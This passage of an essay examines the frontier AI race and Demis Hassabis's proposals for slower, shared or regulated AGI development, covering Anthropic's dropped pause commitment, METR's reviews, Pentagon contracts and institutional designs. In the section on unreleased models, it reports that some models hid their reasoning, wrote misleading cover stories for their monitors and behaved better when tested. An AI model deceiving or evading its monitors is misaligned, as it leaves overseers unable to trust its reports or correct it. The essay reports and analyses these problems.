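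Hassabis's own laboratory was criticised over its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, but did not publish a safety summary until 16 April. The summary was six pages long and gave little detail. Google published a fuller report by the end of the month. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other AI companies had promised to be open about how they assessed risks and how governments and other outsiders were involved.

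In August 2025, sixty British members of Parliament and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI and published by Time, they said the release set "a dangerous precedent". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release, and to say which outsiders had tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

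Because the report was late, people used one of the world's most capable models for three weeks with no way to find out what Google's tests had shown. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. The lawmakers' point about the word "experimental" is also good, because a company could avoid its obligations indefinitely by never declaring a model finished.

These cases fit the theory, but it can explain carelessness in both leaders and followers, so it needs stronger support than a few examples of each. The model predicts that a company will take more risks if it knows it is behind. Google was trying to catch up at the time, and so was Elon Musk's xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later. OpenAI was ahead, but the model also predicts that a leader with a narrow lead will take risks when capabilities are public.

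### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is stronger evidence because the company itself named competition as a reason for changing its safety policy. In September 2023, it had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

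Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said capability thresholds had been much harder to judge than it expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

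That last reason explains why Anthropic might fail to meet its own standard, but not why it would then carry on. The original policy covered this situation by requiring Anthropic to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Stopping alone is unattractive mainly because other companies would continue, and Anthropic doubts that the world would be any safer if it dropped out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and others copy it. If he is right, a company that pauses alone loses influence as well as revenue. But this argument justifies staying at the frontier however dangerous the frontier becomes.

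Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This policy closely resembles the version of the model in which capabilities are public and the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

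Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to rely on any particular promise.

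To comply with its earlier policy, Anthropic built programs called classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these and other stricter safeguards in May 2025 and kept them after it dropped the pause commitment.

### What outside reviewers found

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to let outsiders review it in some circumstances. METR, a research group that assesses the dangers of new models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the danger of AI automating research was very low.

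The most important review came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples the company had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

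The reviewers' reason for agreeing is worrying because models become more capable every few months, so a company that relies on their limitations has less protection with each release. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. But it didn't remove anything, which makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding from criticism.

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the staff's risk analysis. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after a review with extensive access to private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might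 already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic kept the right to redact private information and used that right heavily in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid publishing anything "that could accelerate other AI developers".

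Competition therefore limits what the public can check even when a company invites outsiders in, and six people with access to the evidence can't examine it as well as a whole field could. Secrecy may have a benefit, since rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model take fewer risks when they know less about one another. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can damage trust and make it harder for teams to reach an agreement.

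### Fears about unreleased models

The most alarming claims come from anonymous employees. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

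OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, though worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the concern is also on the record. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was describing his own employer's field and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

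Both companies had powerful models that they hadn't released, which could be read as evidence of restraint. But Mills writes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If so, the careful decision would have had to come before training, as Hassabis wanted.

### Google and the Pentagon

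Google has also abandoned two promises about the use of its AI. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it.

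Ten days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis asked how anyone could stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends". He saw no contradiction, presumably because he doesn't count democratic governments among the bad actors. But when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Google reportedly agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

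In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly said the models were not meant for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. Hundreds of employees had asked the company to refuse classified work.

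Commercial rivalry explains some of this. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic had also opened their models to American defence agencies, so Google was following its competitors. The money can't have mattered much, because the contracts the Pentagon offered Google and three other AI companies in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.2% of the revenue Alphabet reported for a single quarter in 2026.

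Government demands better explain the terms of the 2026 agreement. In February, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement. By April, Google had seen how the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal.

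Rivalry did weaken the companies' position, since the government had other suppliers and could make a stronger threat. But Hassabis's shared laboratory probably would not have kept militaries from using AI. Governments would have paid for the laboratory, and they could have asked for the same uses without bargaining with a company.

### Signs of greater care

AI companies have more precautions in several respects than when ChatGPT came out, whereas a simple race to the bottom would have left them with fewer each year. At the time of its release, none of the leading laboratories had a public policy for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic says it hoped others would copy its policy, and that the ideas later helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competition may even have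 helped, since no company wanted to look less responsible than the others.

Documentation has grown too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models behaving better because they can tell they are being tested. Outsiders also see more than they used to. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine them in a pilot exercise to estimate the danger from AI agents working inside their own companies. METR describes the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions.

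Some companies have given up revenue for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could have used it to break into computers. Amodei listed the delayed release among the company's costly decisions when a critic, Nathan Calvin, questioned its record that October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also cited unusually strict biology filters, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's criticisms included the abandoned pause commitment, enormous spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that the company made real sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced its decisions in several cases.

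A restricted release sometimes reflects government pressure rather than a company's caution. In June 2026 the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners that the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). These delays are better evidence of what governments can do than of how companies behave when left alone. Hassabis took the episode as a reason to replace improvised orders with the standards body he proposed in July.

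A company can do more testing and still become less safe. If it doubles its tests but its new model can do ten times as many dangerous things, each danger gets a fifth as many tests as before. Outside testers may already face a similar problem. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate weeks-long research projects, but it based that judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

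### Would slower development have been safer?

Nobody can compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done without ChatGPT. The years before 2022 are a poor guide because models were much weaker. DeepMind had little reason to check whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon when chatbots could barely answer chemistry questions. A shared laboratory working more slowly would probably have produced fewer safety reports by 2026 than the companies have, because its systems would have been less dangerous, so judging it by the number of reports would make it look careless.

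Even without competitors, scientists in a shared AI project would still have had deadlines and budgets to make them hurry. NASA had no commercial rival for the space shuttle in 1986, but it was under pressure to keep to its schedule. It launched Challenger on a freezing morning after engineers at a contractor had warned that the cold could damage the seals in the rocket boosters.

The best evidence for Hassabis's view comes from Anthropic's difficulty in determining whether its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. By early 2026 its models were passing most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could give an amateur enough help to make a weapon. To find out, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such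 studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A slower schedule would at least have let researchers finish a study while its results still applied to the newest model. The results might have been inconclusive, or managers might have ignored them. But at the current pace, even a company that wants to understand each step before taking the next has to choose between doing that and keeping up with its competitors.

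## Could a slower, shared effort have held?

For Hassabis's preferred path to work, every company and country able to build AGI would have had to join the shared laboratory or stay out of the field, and stick to that choice for ten or twenty years. This might have been possible around 2014, when few people were working on AGI and many of them knew one another, but governments then saw no reason to fund the laboratory. By the time they had a reason, the companies had investors, customers and models valuable enough to steal.

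### How CERN works

CERN studies particle physics on the border between France and Switzerland. Twelve European countries founded it through a treaty that took effect in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Each member has one vote on the council that runs the laboratory and contributes to the budget according to its national income. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total. CERN has about 2,500 staff. More than 10,000 visiting scientists also use its machines, and institutions in their own countries pay their salaries. The treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public.

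Countries accept CERN's terms because none of them wants to pay for a giant accelerator alone, and because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

Parts of CERN's model would suit AGI. Governments could split the cost, and companies could lend researchers to a shared laboratory as universities lend physicists to CERN. But the budget would have to be far larger. CERN's members contribute somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over a hundred times as much on property and equipment in 2025. Open publication would also be a problem, since it would let everyone outside the project learn how to build AGI. And governments would find it hard to keep the ban on military work for a technology their armed forces already use.

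CERN has never needed a monopoly either. Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with it for decades and found the top quark in 1995, and the rivalry did no harm. But a rival to Hassabis's shared laboratory would have restarted the race he wanted to avoid, so he also needed countries to agree not to build AGI anywhere else. CERN offers no model for such an agreement. Hassabis acknowledged this in early 2025, when he suggested pairing a CERN for AGI with something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and placing a kind of technical United Nations above both.

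The closest attempt at such a monopoly failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would risk going first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

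### Three published designs

Researchers have worked out several versions of a CERN for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. The same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, described an AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The project would give safety researchers computing power and access to companies' models. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European-led laboratory that would build its own trustworthy general AI systems.

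| | MAGIC | AI Safety Project | European CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that sign the agreement | Governments, with help from companies and academics | EU countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada |
| Computing power | Sole right to the most powerful training runs | Enough for safety research | A large cluster of its own |
| Private laboratories | Could build only narrower or weaker systems | Carry on, but share models with researchers | Carry on as partners or competitors |
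| Enforcement | Members ban advanced AI development elsewhere | None over developers | None over outsiders |

MAGIC comes closest to what Hassabis described to Abram, because it would stop the race while letting narrow systems flourish. But Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately left aside the hardest part, which is whether governments would agree to the ban. The AI Safety Project would require much less of everyone, but it would not stop the race. Ho and colleagues also worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. The European laboratory would cost an estimated €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. It could give governments a capable system that no company owned, but it would be one more competitor, and the American and Chinese companies would not have to wait for it.

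### What would stop a country or company from defecting?

A promise to wait is hard to keep if one defector can build AGI first and take most of the benefit. Hassabis made this objection in 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told Mallaby that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also shared OpenAI's worry about an overhang, in which a talented programmer in a garage might have the power of a data centre after a ten-year moratorium.

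The garage programmer is also a problem for his own plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train and that better chips and methods halve the cost every year. After ten years it would cost about $10 million, which a medium-sized company can afford. After twenty it would cost less than $10,000, and inspectors who began by watching a few giant data centres would have to watch almost everyone.

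The best reply is that the world's most advanced chips come from very few factories, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A data centre with tens of thousands of these chips uses as much electricity as a town, so it is difficult to hide. Governments could track the chips and inspect the buildings. They wouldn't have to stop every defector, only keep defectors behind a shared project that had the best scientists and most of the chips. This might well work for several years, but it seems much less likely to work for twenty.

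Distrust between the United States and China makes such inspections harder to arrange. After an international AI summit in Paris ended inconclusively in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules work only when most nations agree to them, and pointed to climate change as a warning. That June he called international cooperation "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

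Rivals sometimes share a large scientific project. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its seven members, which include the United States, China and Russia, have kept working together through the war in Ukraine. But ITER was once due to start up in 2016, and under its 2024 schedule, research is due to start in 2034. Its members can be patient because none of them expects fusion to bring profits or military advantage soon, whereas Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years.

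A single project would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only laboratory with AGI could dominate everyone else, and there would be no competitor to turn to. Supporters can answer that the race may also end with one winner, and that dozens of governments on a council are harder to capture than one company's board. But it would be difficult to agree on how to share out the votes. The United States has most of the leading companies, so it would be unlikely to accept one vote among many, as CERN's members do. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill have suggested learning from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States began with 61% of the votes, a share that fell as membership grew, and other countries joined anyway because they wanted satellites. A similar arrangement might bring allies into an AGI project, but China is unlikely to join one that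 Washington controls.

A trained model is much easier to steal than an accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about thirteen minutes. A shared project would have fewer sites to guard than several competing companies, and it could publish its safety findings while keeping its models secret. But it would also employ scientists from many countries, and some of their governments would want the model. Secrecy also doesn't stop others from developing the same capabilities independently. In July 2026 Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models beyond any government's control.

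### DeepMind's attempts at independent oversight

Hassabis had tried to put limits on one company before he called for global ones. When he sold DeepMind in 2014, Google promised an ethics board and the ban on military use that it later dropped. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* suggests that he couldn't hold Google to the ban because only a few technology giants have the computing power he needs for AGI, which gives Google more leverage over him "than he might like to admit".

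Google never published a list of the ethics board's members. The board reportedly met in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and there is no public record of a second meeting. Hassabis was attempting a small version of his shared effort, but he had no way to stop Musk from backing OpenAI instead.

DeepMind's next experiment was more open. In 2016 it recruited a panel of outsiders to review its health business, which was using British hospital records to build an app that alerted doctors to kidney injuries. The panel could investigate the business and publish annual reports, but it couldn't block decisions. In November 2018 Google announced it was absorbing the business, and the panel closed.

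Oversight was also one reason Hassabis and Suleyman tried to take DeepMind out of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind's work would remain subject to an internal review council made up mostly of Google executives.

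The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists these efforts among other failures, including OpenAI's nonprofit board, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Hassabis's hopes for a project like CERN. It describes idealism repeatedly losing to "institutional reality". By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown that the race had too many serious competitors for a few Western laboratories to manage among themselves.

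In DeepMind's own schemes, the people meant to restrain Google had no money, chips or legal powers except those Google gave them, so Google could ignore them or shut the schemes down. A treaty would be stronger in this respect, because member governments have their own money and can pass laws. But members could still withdraw, and no court could make the United States or China rejoin.

Mallaby's account ends with Hassabis settling for a more personal goal: he will try to be present when people make the important decisions. That is reasonable, but he needs to keep enough influence to change those decisions, and he has managed fewer people since he stepped back in August 2026.

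### The standards body Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an institution that would be much easier to create than a CERN for AGI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding. Axios reports that he wanted a majority of its board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

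Hassabis set out how the body would work in his essay:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not it is open. Weaker models from startups and universities are exempt.
2. Companies voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. It updates the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually writes its own secret ones so that companies can't train for them.
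4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Companies would not have to comply with the body at first, but later it could keep a model out of the world's most valuable market. That would be a real power, but a limited one, because the tests come shortly before release, when the company has already trained the model and may have been using it internally for months. If the model failed, the company could keep using it for its own research.

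Semafor took his line about coordinating a slowdown "if deemed necessary" to mean that he was open to a mandated pause. The essay doesn't go quite that far. It leaves unclear who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, and whether a company could refuse.

American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Without that legal backing, FINRA would be only a trade association. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's essay, argued that such early design choices would determine whether an AI version of FINRA worked.

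The plan soon lost its government role. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, which they planned to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reported that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

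The new authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and explain how companies should carry out their existing promises. Its founders were still debating whether it should test models itself. They were considering some independent-minded candidates for scientific adviser, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had defined its enforcement powers. 李 adds that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

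Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the authority will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models and his independent board partly address these concerns, which are harder to address when three market leaders set up the body on their own.

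### Is bad regulation worse than none?

In October, a Chinese article on Hassabis's Wall Street Journal interview, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), reported a remark that seems to point the other way. Hassabis warned that it is completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand. He said the regulation would almost certainly be mistaken, and that mistaken regulation does more harm than none. 程 doesn't say exactly where the remark comes from, so Hassabis may have made it earlier.

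The remark fits his proposal if he was objecting to detailed laws that soon go out of date. In June 2025, The Star reported, he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" because nobody could be sure how the technology would develop or what problems it would cause. His proposed standards body would follow that approach, with tests that change every few months and become compulsory only after they have been shown to work. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he took a similar position on 14 October, calling for a balance between regulation and opportunity.

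Taken literally, though, the warning is hard to reconcile with the July essay. People's poor understanding of AI was his reason to act urgently in July, but a reason not to regulate in October. He could reply that testing a model isn't the same as regulating it, but testing becomes regulation once a failed test keeps the model off the market.

His two positions are consistent if testing comes first and law follows, but this sequence may take too long. If AGI is two or three years away and the voluntary stage lasts a year or two, the binding rules might arrive at about the same time as the system they are meant to govern. Companies also have an interest in prolonging the voluntary stage, and they would supply most of the money.

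### Would he join a pause?

When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis at Davos whether he would support a pause in AI development if everyone else did, he said he thought he would. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. Hassabis also described his hope for an international equivalent of CERN. But he added that it would be no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to stop unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

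He risks little by making this promise, because he won't have to keep it until every competitor has made the same one. It still has some value, because if all the leaders would stop on the same condition, their main problem is checking that the others have stopped, and governments can work on that.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI. Musk and Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis wrote that evening that "the direction is correct", although the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called that day possibly "the day AI changed" but wanted to see whether the CEOs could agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know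 they had only wanted rules that favoured themselves.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies are a year ahead, they can slow down by a year at most. Hassabis thought scientists needed ten or twenty years, so without China's agreement, a Western slowdown could have given them only a small fraction of that time.

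### The agreements on offer in late 2026

Governments have proposed broader agreements than the companies' standards authority, but these commit signatories to less than Hassabis's July proposal would. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

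Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Google's decision isn't good evidence of Hassabis's own view, because he was no longer running Google DeepMind. It still looks awkward beside his calls for international standards, particularly as signing would have done the company little harm.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could reach the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it.

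| Proposal | Who would take part | What happens to a company that refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of frontier models for the American market | Nothing at first; later it can't deploy the model in the United States |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing specified |
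| Manchester Compact | G20 countries, if they agree | Still to be negotiated |

None of these would create a shared laboratory or require anyone to spend an extra decade on AGI, but they might help prepare for something stronger. Inspectors can't enforce a slowdown until countries agree on what to measure, and incident reports could persuade governments that a slowdown is needed. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Mallaby argued that regulation was urgent and that Europe would have to follow the United States' lead. That makes the stalled White House order a bigger setback than Google's missing signature in Paris.

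Some people want development stopped altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign the 2023 letter, in his case because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development, and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre if its owners ignored the ban. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips, but people could still use existing, safer systems.

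Unlike them, Hassabis wants people to build AGI, and he thinks it will probably go well if scientists have time to do it properly. But to get that time, his shared laboratory would have needed most of the draft treaty's measures, including limits on everyone else's computing power and inspectors to enforce them, neither of which is in his July proposal.
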